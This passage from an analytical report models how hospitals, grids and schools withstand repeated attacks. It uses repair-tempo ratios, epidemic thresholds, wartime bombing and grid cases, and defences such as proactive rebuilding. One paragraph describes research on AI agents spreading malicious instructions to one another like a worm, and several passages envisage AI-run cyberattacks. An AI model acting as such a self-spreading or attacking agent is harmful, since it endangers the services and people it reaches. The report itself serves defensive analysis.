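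A hospital could fail in this second way. In the first week of an outage, it might run emergency care with four of its ten computer systems down. By the third week, with tired staff and fewer prepared drugs, it might cope with at most two down. If the repair crew has reduced the number from four to three by then, emergency care fails even though the repair is succeeding. The analyst should check whether the floor will rise during a long outage.

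The other form of compounding damage spreads. Suppose each infected computer would infect b others per day if all the rest were clean, and staff clean infected computers at a rate d, so that each stays infected for 1/d days on average. Let i be the share of computers that are infected. An infected computer wastes some of its attempts on others that are infected already, so new infections come to b·i(1 − i) per day, and

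daily change in i = b·i(1 − i) − d·i.

The two terms balance when 1 − i = d/b, so infection settles at i = 1 − d/b. This level is above zero only if b/d is greater than one. If b/d is less than one, staff clean computers faster than the malware can infect others, and the outbreak dies out.

If each infected computer infects another every two days and staff need five days to clean it, b/d is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. In a network of 1,000 computers, the number infected settles at about 600. Starting from a single computer, it passes 300 after roughly three weeks. To stop the spread, staff would have to clean computers in under two days on average. The number b/d is a kind of tempo ratio that uses the time between infections instead of the time between attacks, and one is again a true threshold. The ordinary tempo ratio would not reveal the problem, since even one break-in a decade is enough to start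 the outbreak. The calculation assumes that a cleaned computer can be reinfected. If staff also close the hole that let the malware in, it eventually runs out of computers to infect.

### How the network changes the threshold

The calculation so far treats the network as well mixed, meaning that any computer can infect any other. Most networks have departments and hubs. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks*, use a threshold that takes the links into account. It starts from a table with a row and a column for every computer, with a 1 where two computers have a link and a 0 where they don't. The largest eigenvalue of this table, λ, is a single number that measures how well connected the network is. If b now stands for the infection rate along one link, infection dies out when

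b/d < 1/λ.

If every computer has 20 links, λ is 20, and b/d has to stay below 0.05 for each link. When some computers have more links than others, λ lies between the average number of links and the highest. A hub can raise λ well above the average. For example, a file server linked to 400 computers that have no other links also gives a λ of 20, although the average computer has only about two links.

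Hoang and Nguyen prove that the threshold for a whole network is never higher than the threshold for any community within it. An infection that can persist in one department can therefore persist in the whole hospital. They simulated an infection among 369 people in the English town of Haslemere, using contacts recorded by wearable sensors. At a b/d of 0.296, the infection could not survive in two of the eight communities on their own, but it persisted in all eight because the other six kept reinfecting those two. A department that cleans its own computers quickly enough may still never be rid of the malware if its neighbours are slow.

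The eigenvalue test is reliable only below the threshold, where infection dies out quickly. Above it, infection may or may not persist. Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi (2016), in *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models*, give the star-shaped network, like the file server above, as a case where the threshold is too strict. For networks with a few enormous hubs, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that the threshold falls towards zero, which would make almost any malware unstoppable. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) cautions against taking that literally, because every finite network has a threshold above zero. It also notes that infection always disappears eventually in the exact model. Well above the threshold, however, that can take far longer than a hospital could cope with.

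Researchers have begun to apply these models to AI agents that pass malicious instructions to one another. *AgentWorm* (2026) combines infection rates from experiments with an assumption that people clean 5% of infected agents in each round of contact, and reports a ratio far above one. The ratio is projected for a uniform network, not measured in a real outbreak, but it suggests that occasional manual cleaning would be much too slow.

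A measured spreading rate can be misleading late in an outbreak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracks the reproduction number, the average number of agents that each infected agent goes on to infect. In its experiments, this number fell below one as uninfected agents ran out. A defender who saw only the late figure might think the cleaning was working when few agents were left to infect. Averages can also hide a few agents that do most of the spreading. In one run, 20 of the 23 infected agents belonged to a chain of infections that began with the same agent.

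### Choosing the calculation that fits

The choice depends mainly on what happens when an attack lands on a half-finished repair.

| What happens | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The repair carries on unchanged | No added work: 1 ÷ (1 + r) | A second cut in a power line that crews are already replacing |
| The repair starts again | Restart: e^(−r) | Ransomware that locks rebuilt machines with the rest |
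| New damage waits its turn | Queue: 1 − r | Substations that all need the same repair crew |
| Repair slows down as more breaks | Flow-kick: size of blow and interval | A grid that needs live stations to restart dead ones |
| Damage spreads without a new attack | Epidemic threshold: b/d, or b/d against 1/λ | Malware that copies itself from computer to computer |

Choosing whether to calculate the ratio for one school or for all schools together can matter more than the estimates used. The last section's high estimate was about one damaging attack per school every three months. With a ten-day rebuild, the ratio for one school is about 0.11. If every school has its own crew and further hits during a rebuild add no work, about 184 of the 204 schools are working at any time. If all 204 share three crews, the ratio must compare the total work with the crews' combined capacity. About 2.2 attacks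 a day, each requiring ten crew-days, create 22 crew-days of work per day. Three crews can complete only three, so the ratio is about 7.3.

The backlog in this case can't grow forever, because there are only 204 schools and hitting one that is already closed adds no repair work. The three crews finish about 110 repairs a year, and each open school is hit about four times a year, so repairs match new closures when about 28 schools are open. That is 14% of the schools, compared with 90% in the other case under the same attacks. Under the middle estimate, the ratio would be below 0.1 even with three shared crews.

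Some cases fall between the no-added-work rule and the restart rule, such as a second ransomware attack that destroys half of the hospital's rebuilt machines. The analyst can then calculate the result under both rules and see whether the answer changes. At a ratio of 0.1 the rules give 91% and 90%, so the choice hardly matters, but at a ratio of 2 they give 33% and 14%, so it's worth finding out more.

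All the simple rules also assume that a repaired system is as good as it was before the attack. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) calls this perfect repair and contrasts it with minimal repair, which gets a system running again without making it less likely to fail. It considers neither realistic for most systems and recommends models that allow for repairs between these two extremes. For an attacked hospital, minimal repair would mean restoring the computers but leaving the stolen password in use. The next attack would then probably come sooner than the average interval, so the analyst should use the shorter interval for the ratio.

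A hospital that doesn't know which rule applies can find out by announcing a second attack halfway through a recovery drill and timing how much longer the rebuild takes. If it takes no longer, attacks during a repair add no work. If staff have to start over, the restart rule applies. If the second attack adds another ten days to what was left, the second repair is waiting for the same staff to finish the first.

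## Checking the calculation against real campaigns

Few campaigns can test the calculation, because a test requires an adversary to strike the same function repeatedly while someone records the repairs. No AI-run campaign has met both conditions yet. The nearest substitutes are the bombing of German industry in the Second World War, Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid, and two ransomware attacks on the Costa Rican state in 2022.

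### The Leuna fuel plant, 1944

Nearly all of Germany's aviation fuel came from synthetic plants, the largest of which was at Leuna, near Leipzig. American bombers first hit it on 12 May 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945), which draws on the plant's records and interviews with its officials, counts 22 raids on Leuna and gives dates for 12 of them.

| Raid | Days since the last raid | Time until some production resumed | Highest recorded output before the next raid |
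|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | – | About 10 days | Partial |
| 28 May | 16 | 6 days | 75% of capacity |
| 7 July | 40 | 2 days | 53% |
| 20 July | 13 | 3 days | 35% |
| 28 and 29 July | 8, then 1 | No restart | 0 |
| 24 August | 26 | No restart | 0 |
| 11 and 13 September | 18, then 2 | No restart | 0 |
| 28 September | 15 | No restart | 0 |
| 7 October | 9 | 7 days | Partial |
| 2 November | 26 | Brief interruption | 28%, on 20 November |

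From 12 May to 7 October, the raids on Leuna came 14.8 days apart on average. After the first four, workers had part of the plant running again in an average of 5.25 days. If the function is "some production", the tempo ratio is 5.25 ÷ 14.8, or about 0.35. The no-added-work, restart and queue rules then predict some production on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the days.

The plant ran on only 56 of the 148 days, or 38%. Up to 28 July it ran on 73% of days, much as the rules predict, but for the next 71 days it didn't run at all, even though one gap between raids lasted 26 days. A recovery time estimated from the first four raids would have been at most a fifth of the time needed after the raids of late July.

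The reason repair suddenly took so long is uncertain. Bombers hit the plant on two consecutive days, which may have done much more damage than a single raid. Earlier restarts had probably been patch jobs that left a lot of work undone. By July the bombers had also hit every other major synthetic fuel plant in Germany, so Leuna was competing with them for workers and materials. The last two explanations would fit the queue rule, with unfinished work piling up from one raid to the next. Before late July the restart rule fits better, because each raid cut output to zero whatever level it had reached.

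Leuna's peaks fell from 75% to 53% and then 35% because the bombers came back sooner, even though the crews were repairing the plant faster. Output rose by about two points a day after the raid of 28 May, by more than four after 7 July and by five after 20 July. The falling peaks resemble those of the hospital network in the previous section, which recovered a little less after every blow. An analyst who has only the peaks can't tell slower repair from more frequent attacks, and the two call for different remedies.

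Early July would have been an especially bad time to judge the plant's resilience. It had just reached three quarters of capacity, but only because the bombers had been supporting the Normandy landings and had not raided it for 40 days.

A stricter level of recovery would have given a better warning. Leuna needed about five weeks to return to 75%, which makes the ratio about 2.4. The plant spent at most a week of the 148 days at that level. It never recovered fully, so its full recovery time is unknown, but a synthetic rubber plant at Hüls offers a comparison. After a single raid in June 1943, Hüls was closed for a month, reached 72% of capacity after three months and returned to full production after seven. If Leuna had also needed seven months, its ratio for full output would have been about 14. The same raids on Leuna therefore give a ratio of 0.35, 2.4 or 14, depending on the level of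 recovery used.

Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity over the whole campaign, and keeping it that low took 6,552 bomber flights. Six heavy raids in November and December were largely ineffective because of bad weather, so an analyst should count them as attempted rather than successful attacks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Twenty Missions in Hell* (2007) reports that 683 heavy bombers set out for Leuna on 2 November and 38 were lost. The Strategic Bombing Survey calls the same raid small, presumably because it did little damage to the plant. At least 1,700 anti-aircraft guns and a smoke screen protected Leuna, so its output reflects those defenses as well as repair.

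### From fuel plants to fuel at the front

The function that mattered for the German armed forces was fuel supply. Synthetic fuel plants made about 310,000 tons a month before the raids, 107,000 in June 1944 and 17,000 in September. Germany put up to 350,000 people to work repairing, dispersing and burying its fuel plants, but from May onwards it used more fuel than it produced.

Fuel stocks hid the problem for about six months. The army then began its December offensive without enough fuel to sustain it, hoping to capture some on the way. In early 1945 it massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula but lacked the fuel to move them. A buffer that lasts months can therefore make a failing repair effort look adequate until long after the ratio has risen above one.

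Outsiders also misjudged the remaining output while the campaign was under way. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, *IMPACT*, a classified American bulletin, estimated that the synthetic plants were running at 20% of capacity in September. German records that the Americans later captured imply that output was about 5% of its level before the raids. Capacity and earlier output aren't quite the same, but that doesn't explain so large a gap. Estimates of damage during a current war deserve at least as much caution.

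### The ball-bearing raids, 1943

American bombers had tried a similar campaign a year earlier against the factories at Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's ball bearings. The first raid, on 17 August 1943, cut Schweinfurt's September output to 35% of its earlier level. If the other factories kept up their production, Germany lost about a third of its supply. The bombers returned on 14 October, 58 days later, and again did severe damage.

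The Americans then stayed away for four months because they were losing too many bombers to German fighters and guns. They had lost 36 of 200 in August and 62 of 228 in October. Meanwhile, Germany gave one official first claim on workers and materials for the bearing industry, moved production to other sites, and redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. Many machines had survived in the wrecked buildings. Output had returned to its earlier level by the autumn of 1944, despite further raids.

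The Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks measurably affected essential war production. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that steady follow-up raids would soon have halted armaments production. Nobody can test his claim, since the follow-up came too late. It is compatible with the survey's finding, because ten raids in five months might have stopped war production even though two raids and a long pause did not.

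The tempo ratio is a poor guide to what happened at Schweinfurt. Recovery took up to a year, and the first two gaps between raids averaged about three months, so the ratio for full output could have been as high as four. That is worse than Leuna's 2.4 for 75% of capacity, yet Leuna's customers ran out of fuel while Schweinfurt's were barely affected. One reason is that later raids lengthened the recovery, so a year overestimates R. More important, much of the production survived the raids, and stocks and substitutes covered the shortfall. If the analyst defines the function as armaments production and sets the floor for that, the raids never pushed output below it.

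An attack on aircraft factories in February 1944 had much the same result. Bombers dropped 3,636 tons on them in one week, yet the German air force accepted more new aircraft in March than in January. The industry had spare capacity and could spread its work over many small sites, which the huge, complex fuel plants could not easily do. The Strategic Bombing Survey concluded from these raids that knocking out a single industry with the weapons of the time required continuous attack.

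### Ukraine's grid, 2022–26

Russia has been attacking Ukraine's power system since October 2022. *The Staying Power of Ukrainian Lights* (Jermalavičius, Rõigas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the country had lost more than half of its pre-invasion generating capacity by early summer 2024, but the system did not collapse. In 2025 Russia attacked energy sites 4,500 times and households spent 1,951 hours without power, about 22% of the year, by the IEA's figures. In mid-January 2026, power stations could supply about 11 gigawatts (GW) when demand was 18 GW.

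An attack every two hours would give far too high a ratio because, as in the example of the 365 firms, the attacks hit many sites and many different crews repair them. The Kyiv region shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Izvestia Ukraine's *Десять енергооб’єктів пошкоджено за тиждень* (2026) reports that Russia damaged ten of the energy company DTEK's sites there in one week of November 2026 and that engineers took four days to reconnect 203,000 families. Dividing four days by the 0.7 days between hits gives a ratio of nearly six, which would suggest that the region was always without power. But more than 200 crews worked each day, so repairs at one site didn't have to wait for repairs at another.

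Working backwards from the outages is more useful. If a household lacks power for 22% of the year, its ratio is 0.22 under the queue rule, 0.25 under the restart rule and 0.29 under the no-added-work rule. This estimate is crude because many of the hours without power were cuts the grid operator scheduled to share out a shortage, and had nothing to do with damage to the household's own line. Still, a figure of around 0.25 fits a country where power keeps being restored.

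Generating capacity gives a much worse ratio. Matuszak (2026), in *Racing against the next winter*, estimates that attacks damaged or destroyed about 9 GW in the winter of 2025–26, more than half of the capacity available beforehand. Ukraine planned to repair or rebuild 4 GW before the following winter and to add 1.5 GW in small new plants. The queue rule fits here because every wrecked power station adds to the restoration work. The ratio of new damage to planned restoration over the year is 9 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.6. Even if Ukraine carried out the whole plan and Russia hit nothing over the summer, 3.5 GW would be missing.

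The two results differ because the grid has a fast repair process and a slow one. Matuszak reports that crews can usually fix drone damage within several hours to half a day, and by mid-March 2026 Ukrainians had some days without electricity restrictions. Replacing large equipment takes far longer. Kyiv Independent's *Destroy. Fix. Repeat* (2025) reports that production takes up to three months for lower-voltage equipment and up to a year for 750-kilovolt equipment, the highest voltage, which few countries use. The state grid operator, Ukrenergo, had by then used up nearly all the suitable second-hand stock. The head of DTEK's recovery office warned in November 2025 that compatible spares could run out within a year.

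*Russia has damaged more than 800 Ukrainian energy assets since September* (Shakhova, 2026) reports that Russia had attacked energy sites more than 350 times from the start of September to 30 October 2026, damaging more than 800 pieces of equipment. *Російські атаки пошкодили понад 800 одиниць обладнання на енергооб’єктах* (ForUA, 2026) reports that the energy minister told parliament about 350 of those pieces were beyond repair. If losses continued at that rate, about 175 a month, and each replacement took three months, Ukraine would be short of about 525 pieces at any time once the spares were gone.

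The pace seems to have risen in November. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) reports the ministry's count of more than 1,000 strikes between September and 21 November. Taken literally, the two totals imply about 650 in three weeks, while KP.UA's *У ДТЕК розповіли про ситуацію з електрикою* reports 128 attacks in one week of early November. One attack may include several strikes, so subtracting one total from the other isn't a reliable way to find a trend.

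#### Whether repair is being overwhelmed

Oleksandr Danylyuk, an associate fellow of the British defence institute RUSI, told ABC News that the attacks are overwhelming Ukraine's ability to repair the damage. Much of the evidence from this autumn supports him. Most regions have hourly schedules of power cuts. Culverwell (2026) reports in *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* that the year's largest attack on energy sites halted three of DTEK's power plants on 3 November. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Fix it, get hit again* that the grid operator extended round-the-clock outages to most regions a month later.

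Other evidence shows that the grid still recovers. The energy minister said crews restored power to nearly 15 million customers in November, some of them presumably more than once (Укрінформ, *Лише за три дні зими РФ завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці*, 2026). Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research centre, sees no engineering reason to expect total collapse, though he says the grid could not operate without foreign money (NV, *Why autumn Russian strikes are already cutting power, subway runs, and water*, 2026). Ukraine has also come through four winters of attacks, the last with widespread loss of heating.

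Both readings can be right, because they concern different functions. The fast repairs are keeping some electricity flowing to most homes, while the slow ones are falling behind the damage. How long the fast repairs can continue without the slow ones remains in dispute. Each winter that starts with fewer power stations and spares means longer cuts for the same number of hits, and at some point the cuts leave a minimum need, such as heated homes, unmet. Parts of Kyiv reached that point last winter. On several occasions, about 6,000 of the city's 11,000 apartment blocks lost heating for days. When Russia destroyed one heating plant in February, about 1,100 blocks lost their supply permanently.

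Winter is also a fixed deadline, like an election day. In April, Matuszak warned that Russia might wait until autumn to hit the repaired plants, when no time would be left to restore them before the cold.

#### How Russia lengthens the repairs

At Leuna the repair crews became faster as the campaign went on. In Ukraine, Russian forces have worked to prevent that by hitting a site, waiting for the repair crews to arrive and then striking again. Even an approaching drone can send crews into shelters. Such strikes shorten the interval between attacks and lengthen the recovery time, so an analyst who estimates the two separately will get a ratio that is too low.

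Russia has also changed its targets. Katola (2026) reports in *Russia changes tactics against Ukraine's grid to drag out repairs* that Ukraine has protected its largest transformers fairly well, so Russia now attacks the smaller switches and relays around them, which take a long time to replace. A recovery time based on last year's damage can therefore be out of date even if the repair crews and the number of hits stay the same.

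Restoring power causes some damage too. When it returns, people switch on their heaters and boilers at the same moment, and the overloaded local networks break down again. DTEK was dealing with hundreds of such faults a day in November.

#### The part played by air defence

Ukraine's survival isn't evidence that resilience suffices, because air defences have intercepted many of the attacks, which counts as interdiction here. Jermalavičius and colleagues attribute the grid's endurance to a combination of factors, including spare pre-war capacity, connections to the rest of Europe, foreign aid and the priority the government gave to air defence.

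A rough calculation shows how much interdiction could matter. If air defences stop 80% of incoming weapons, five times as many would get through without them. If outages grew in proportion, the household ratio would rise from 0.22–0.29 to 1.1–1.4. Under the restart rule, a household would then have power about 28% of the time, compared with 78% in 2025.

The actual interception rate varies a lot by weapon and by month. Ukrainian forces intercepted only 27% of missiles in the first half of November 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent. A military analyst told NV that faster drones have since made the defences less reliable, so they no longer consistently stop 80 to 90% of aerial threats. A drop from 90% to 80% doubles the number of weapons that get through, and therefore the ratio, even if the number of launches stays the same.

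### Costa Rica, 2022

On 18 April 2022, Costa Rica's finance ministry shut down its tax and customs systems after an attack by the ransomware group Conti. The government declared a national emergency on 8 May. On 31 May, while the ministry was still rebuilding, a second group, Hive, attacked the national health service, which switched off its digital patient records and went back to paper. Thousands of patients lost appointments. The ministry reopened its online tax system on 13 June.

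Each function suffered only one damaging attack, so neither has an interval between attacks to compare with its recovery time. The tax system was down for 56 days and the two attacks were 43 days apart, but the second attack didn't hit the tax system or undo any of its repair. Dividing 56 by 43 therefore gives a ratio, 1.3, that doesn't apply to either function.

For the state as a whole, the attacks should be considered together, using the queue rule, if both victims depended on the same few specialists. But the health service had its own computer department, and foreign governments and companies sent help, so the overlap probably delayed repairs less than it would have in a country that had to manage alone. Nobody seems to have measured how long the delay was.

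The attackers may not have been independent either. On the day of the second attack, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that ransomware experts suspected the same criminals were behind both, and that Hive was helping members of Conti move to new operations. If so, an analyst who added separate attack rates for the two groups would count some of the same people twice.

### The results side by side

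| Case and function | Average attack interval | Recovery time | Function retained | Tempo ratio | Repair rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuna, May–October 1944: some production | 15 days | 5 days after the first four raids | 38% of days | 0.35 | Restart, then probably queue |
| Leuna, same period: 75% of capacity | 15 days | About 5 weeks | At most 7 of 148 days | 2.4 | Restart |
| Schweinfurt, 1943–44: full output | About 3 months | Up to a year | 35% a month after the first raid | Up to 4 | Unclear; stocks and substitutes covered the loss |
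| Ukraine, 2025: power at home | Not meaningful for one home | Hours for most drone damage | 78% of hours | 0.2 to 0.3, inferred from outages | Mixed |
| Ukraine, 2025–26: generating capacity | Continuous | 5.5 GW planned in a year, against 9 GW damaged | 11 of 18 GW in January 2026 | 1.6 | Queue |
| Costa Rica, 2022: online tax system | No second attack | 56 days | None online during the outage | Not defined | None |

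The ratio gave the right warning at Leuna when the production threshold was 75% of capacity, but the wrong one when the threshold was any production at all. For Schweinfurt, it predicted a failure that did not happen. A ratio above one was therefore a reason to check stocks and substitutes. A ratio below one was reliable only if the recovery time used to calculate it was accurate.

### What carries over to AI-run attacks

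Leuna's patched-up restarts closely resemble Maersk's recovery from NotPetya, when the machines were running weeks before staff had finished rebuilding the software. A second attack in the third week would have hit a company that looked recovered but was still rebuilding. For a hospital under repeated attack, the analyst should therefore measure how long it takes to return to a level of operation that staff could sustain, and should expect the third or fourth recovery to differ from the first. It may be quicker, because crews learn, or much slower, because they have used up their spares and put off the harder repairs.

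Attackers of computer networks will probably also target whatever takes longest to replace, which might be the backups or the database that controls who can use what. AI agents that can examine hundreds of networks at once might find such weak points sooner than Russian planners found the ones they targeted.

Attackers stand to lose very different things in a bombing raid and in an attack by AI agents. The Americans stopped flying to Schweinfurt because they were losing up to a quarter of their bombers on a single raid. An attacker using AI agents risks accounts, servers and the secrecy of a software flaw, and can usually replace the first two within days. But AI agents need a new flaw once their target has fixed the old one, while a bomb works just as well on a rebuilt factory. Wartime intervals between attacks could therefore be too long or too short for AI-run attacks, and the analyst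 should take the interval from evidence about the particular attackers.

Spare parts matter less when the damage is only to software. A hospital can restore its records from the same offline backup ten times, but each spare transformer can be used only once. A purely digital campaign would be unlikely to cause the kind of slow loss that threatens Ukraine's grid, unless the attackers reached the backups or the staff who rebuild the systems left. If an AI-run attack damaged physical equipment through the computers that control it, defenders would face the same years-long waits for transformers.

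AI agents can also hit more places at once. Russia needed a large part of its missile and drone production to make about a dozen attacks a day on energy sites, while the PaperCut agents broke into several times as many organisations in an hour. If even a tenth of those break-ins had caused outages, the victims would have competed for the same specialists. Schools and small hospitals have no obvious equivalent to the 200 crews that let DTEK repair its ten damaged sites at the same time.

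None of these campaigns tests the epidemic threshold. Bomb damage at Leuna did not spread to Schweinfurt, and even the cascading blackouts that crossed seven Ukrainian regions on 31 January 2026 ended once operators reconnected the grid. An analyst worried about self-spreading malware therefore has to rely on outbreaks such as NotPetya.

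## Lowering the ratio without stopping the attacker

A hospital with a tempo ratio of 2 can still change two of the three numbers behind it. Suppose again that attackers make 40 attempts a day, one in 200 does damage, and a rebuild takes ten days. If better logins cut the share to one in 400 and better preparation cuts the rebuild to five days, the ratio becomes

40 × (1 ÷ 400) × 5 = 0.5.

Each change halves the ratio, so together they cut it to a quarter. Under the queue rule, the hospital goes from having an endless backlog to being fully working half the time. To be fully working 90% of the time, it needs a ratio of 0.1, which it could reach if one attempt in 800 did damage and rebuilding took two days.

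Halving either number has the same effect on the ratio, so the hospital can start with whichever is cheaper to reduce. Some measures improve one number but worsen the other. For example, a backup tape in a vault is harder to wipe than a backup on the network, but it takes longer to restore from.

### Spares held in advance

Spares shorten the recovery time. *Holding the Grid* (2026), an account of Ukraine's wartime power system by the Ukrainian think tank DIXI Group, finds that standard repair kits and mobile substations did more to speed recovery than the amount of money available. Pre-stocked warehouses and a common list of critical parts cut restoration time from weeks to days.

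Suppose a group of ten utilities loses one large transformer every six months on average. A new one takes three years to arrive, while a spare takes two weeks to install. The tempo ratio for keeping every substation equipped is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 without spares and about 0.08 if a spare is always available.

Keeping a spare in stock is the hard part. If the utilities order a replacement after each loss, they have an average of six on order. If attacks are random and the utilities stock nine spares, then 92% of the time no substation is waiting for the factory. If attacks become twice as frequent, that falls to 24%. An analyst who uses the two-week recovery time should therefore also give the attack rate at which the stock runs out.

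Standard designs make each spare more useful. If the ten utilities use incompatible transformers and keep one spare each, all ten are fully equipped only 27% of the time. Sharing one design and pooling their spares raises this to 96%. Manufacturers currently make little more than one large transformer per design, so most utilities are closer to the first case.

A hospital's equivalent is a store of clean laptops that staff can hand out within hours. The laptops need regular updates, because one left in a cupboard for a year lacks that year's security fixes.

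### Many small units instead of a few large ones

Replacing a large plant with many small ones reduces how much capacity each attack removes. Suppose attackers hit a region's only power station every ten days and repair takes thirty. The ratio is 3, and under the no-added-work rule the station runs 25% of the time. If forty small plants replace it and the attackers still land one hit every ten days, each plant is hit about once in 400 days. If each has its own repair crew, its ratio is 0.075 and about 93% of the capacity is running on average.

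With only one crew for all forty plants, the ratio is still 3, because the crew gets thirty days of repair work every ten days. Small plants then help only if they are quicker to repair. If each repair took three days, the ratio would be 0.3.

The IEA's *Empowering Ukraine Through a Decentralised Electricity System* (2024) estimates that rebuilding with small gas turbines and engines alone would cost $13.4 billion up front. A mix that includes solar, wind and batteries would cost $15.5 billion to $23 billion, but would lower annual system costs by about 5.6%, mainly through savings on fuel and imports. These estimates do not include the value of surviving attacks.

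Small plants still depend on the grid, so one hit on a substation can cut off all forty plants behind it. DIXI Group reports that in several Russian attacks, damaged substations and lines limited supply, rather than a lack of generation.

Small units may also share software. Grid operators need to monitor and control thousands of them remotely, and if all the units run the same control program, one flaw could expose them all. AI agents that can enter 11 organisations in 26 seconds would gain much more from such a flaw than a drone crew would. A utility can still use standard parts such as identical transformers, because damage to one doesn't spread to the next, while varying the software that controls them.

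### Manual fallback

In the Ukrainian blackout of December 2015, the attackers disabled much of the remote-control equipment, so crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours. This worked because the breakers could still be operated manually and the companies still employed people who knew how to do it.

A fallback doesn't speed up the main repair, and it helps only in outages shorter than the time it can run. Suppose extra staff and training let the hospital run emergency care on paper for ten days instead of four. Under the restart rule, outages at a ratio of 2 last 32 days on average, so ten days isn't enough. At a ratio of 0.5, with a five-day rebuild, they average about six and a half days, and paper covers most of them. A fallback is therefore most useful once other measures have lowered the ratio.

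Manual work also creates a backlog. If each day on paper creates half a day of typing, a ten-day outage adds five days before the electronic records are complete. A doctor who checks a patient's allergies in that period may get an out-of-date list.

### Hardening and the number of attempts

Hardening lowers the share of attacks that do damage. DIXI Group warns that unprotected sites deteriorate faster than crews can restore them, and recommends building protection into every repair instead of adding it later. The IEA found that although air defence and physical protection had repelled most attacks on Ukraine's power system by late 2024, the rest still did extensive damage.

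An attacker can also respond by making more attempts. If staff training halves the share of fake emails that hospital employees fall for, an attacker can cancel the gain by using AI to write twice as many. Requiring a physical key to log in avoids this problem, because stolen passwords don't work without the key, however many the attacker has. Against attackers who can easily make more attempts, the hospital should prefer hardening that blocks a route completely to hardening that only makes each attempt less likely to succeed.

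The failure rates of two layers of protection multiply only if the layers fail independently. Two independent layers that each stop nine attempts in ten together let through one in a hundred. If the same attempts get past both, for example because one stolen phone defeats both, they let through one in ten.

### Rebuilding before anyone notices a break-in

So far the hospital has started repairs only after noticing an attack. But an intruder may stay hidden for weeks while the compromised computer appears to work normally. Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* therefore describes a system that rebuilds every computer on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a break-in.

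Their system keeps several copies of a service on separate computers. Up to f of them may be compromised at once and may send false answers or none at all. The system needs at least 3f + 1 copies, for a reason that Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, explain with a stored value. Suppose the service is a hospital's prescription record and there are n copies:

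1. Up to f copies may not respond, so the system has to accept a new prescription once n − f copies have stored it.
2. A later query may get its answer from a different group of n − f copies.
3. Any two groups of that size have at least n − 2f copies in common.
4. Up to f of those may be compromised, which leaves n − 3f sound copies that hold the new prescription.

At least one such copy must exist, so n must be greater than 3f. The hospital needs four copies to survive the compromise of one. A ward's computer accepts an answer once f + 1 copies agree on it, since at least one of them must be sound.

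With rebuilding, an attacker has to compromise more than f copies within a single window, instead of collecting them over the years. The window is the longest time a copy can stay compromised before its rebuild is complete, plus a margin of two changes of the secret keys the copies use to recognise each other's messages.

Castro and Liskov tested this with four copies of a file server and rebuilt one copy at a time so the other three could keep working. They simulated the restarts and some of the protective hardware.

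| Test | Longest rebuild of one copy | Window | Slowdown from rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small file system, 30-second restart | 43 seconds | 4 minutes | 16% |
| Large file system, 30-second restart | 144 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 2% |
| Small file system, 1-second restart | 13 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 27% |

Suppose an attacker compromises one of the hospital's four copies every five days on average, at random times. Without rebuilding, the attacker holds two after about ten days, and the hospital can no longer rely on its records. If rebuilding cuts the window to 10.5 minutes, only about one break-in in 690 comes soon enough after another for the attacker to hold two copies at once. At the same rate of break-ins, that happens about once in nine years.

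The nine-year figure depends on the break-ins being independent. If all four copies run the same software, an attacker who can exploit one flaw can compromise them all within seconds, and no realistic window is short enough. Castro and Liskov say that copies help little if they tend to fail together. They suggest using different operating systems, administrators and locations, which cost more to run. The method also does not protect secrecy, because an intruder who controls one copy can read the patient records on it.

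The attacker must be unable to tamper with the rebuild. If a hospital rebuilt its systems every ten minutes from an infected disk image, it would reinstall the intruder each time. Castro and Liskov start the rebuild from a small program in memory that nobody can alter without physical access, and they keep each copy's private key in a separate chip.

### How often to rebuild a single system

Many hospitals can't afford four different versions of everything. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies the simpler case of one system that an attacker and a defender keep taking from each other. Whoever moved last controls it. Each move uses resources, and neither player knows who is in control until making a move. The hospital moves by doing a clean rebuild with new passwords, and the attacker moves by breaking in again.

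If both players move at regular intervals and start at a random time, the slower player's share of control is

a ÷ (2b),

where a is the slower player's number of moves per day and b is the faster player's. The faster player moves every 1/b days. The chance that the slower player moves in any one of those intervals is a/b, and that move comes on average halfway through, so the slower player keeps control for the remaining half.

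If the hospital rebuilds a server daily and the attacker breaks in every ten days, the attacker has control for 0.1 ÷ (2 × 1) = 5% of the time. If those rates are swapped, the hospital has control for only 5% of the time. When the hospital is faster, a/b, the break-in rate divided by the rebuild rate, is a kind of tempo ratio, with the time between rebuilds in place of the recovery time.

Real rebuilds also interrupt service. If each takes an hour, daily rebuilding takes the hospital offline about 4% of the time, on top of the 5% lost to the attacker. Rebuilding every six hours would cut the loss from attacks to about 1%, but the hospital would lose 17% to rebuilds. In this example the total loss is smallest, at about 9%, with a rebuild roughly every 22 hours. Rotating several copies, as Castro and Liskov do, avoids most of the downtime from rebuilding.

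A regular rebuild schedule fails if the attacker learns it. An attacker who can break in as often as the hospital rebuilds would normally have control half the time, but one who strikes just after each rebuild has it almost all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that completely random intervals remove the advantage of timing. An attacker who breaks in as often, on average, as the hospital rebuilds then has control at most about 63% of the time. However, random intervals would give the attacker who breaks in every ten days control for 10% of the time instead of 5%.

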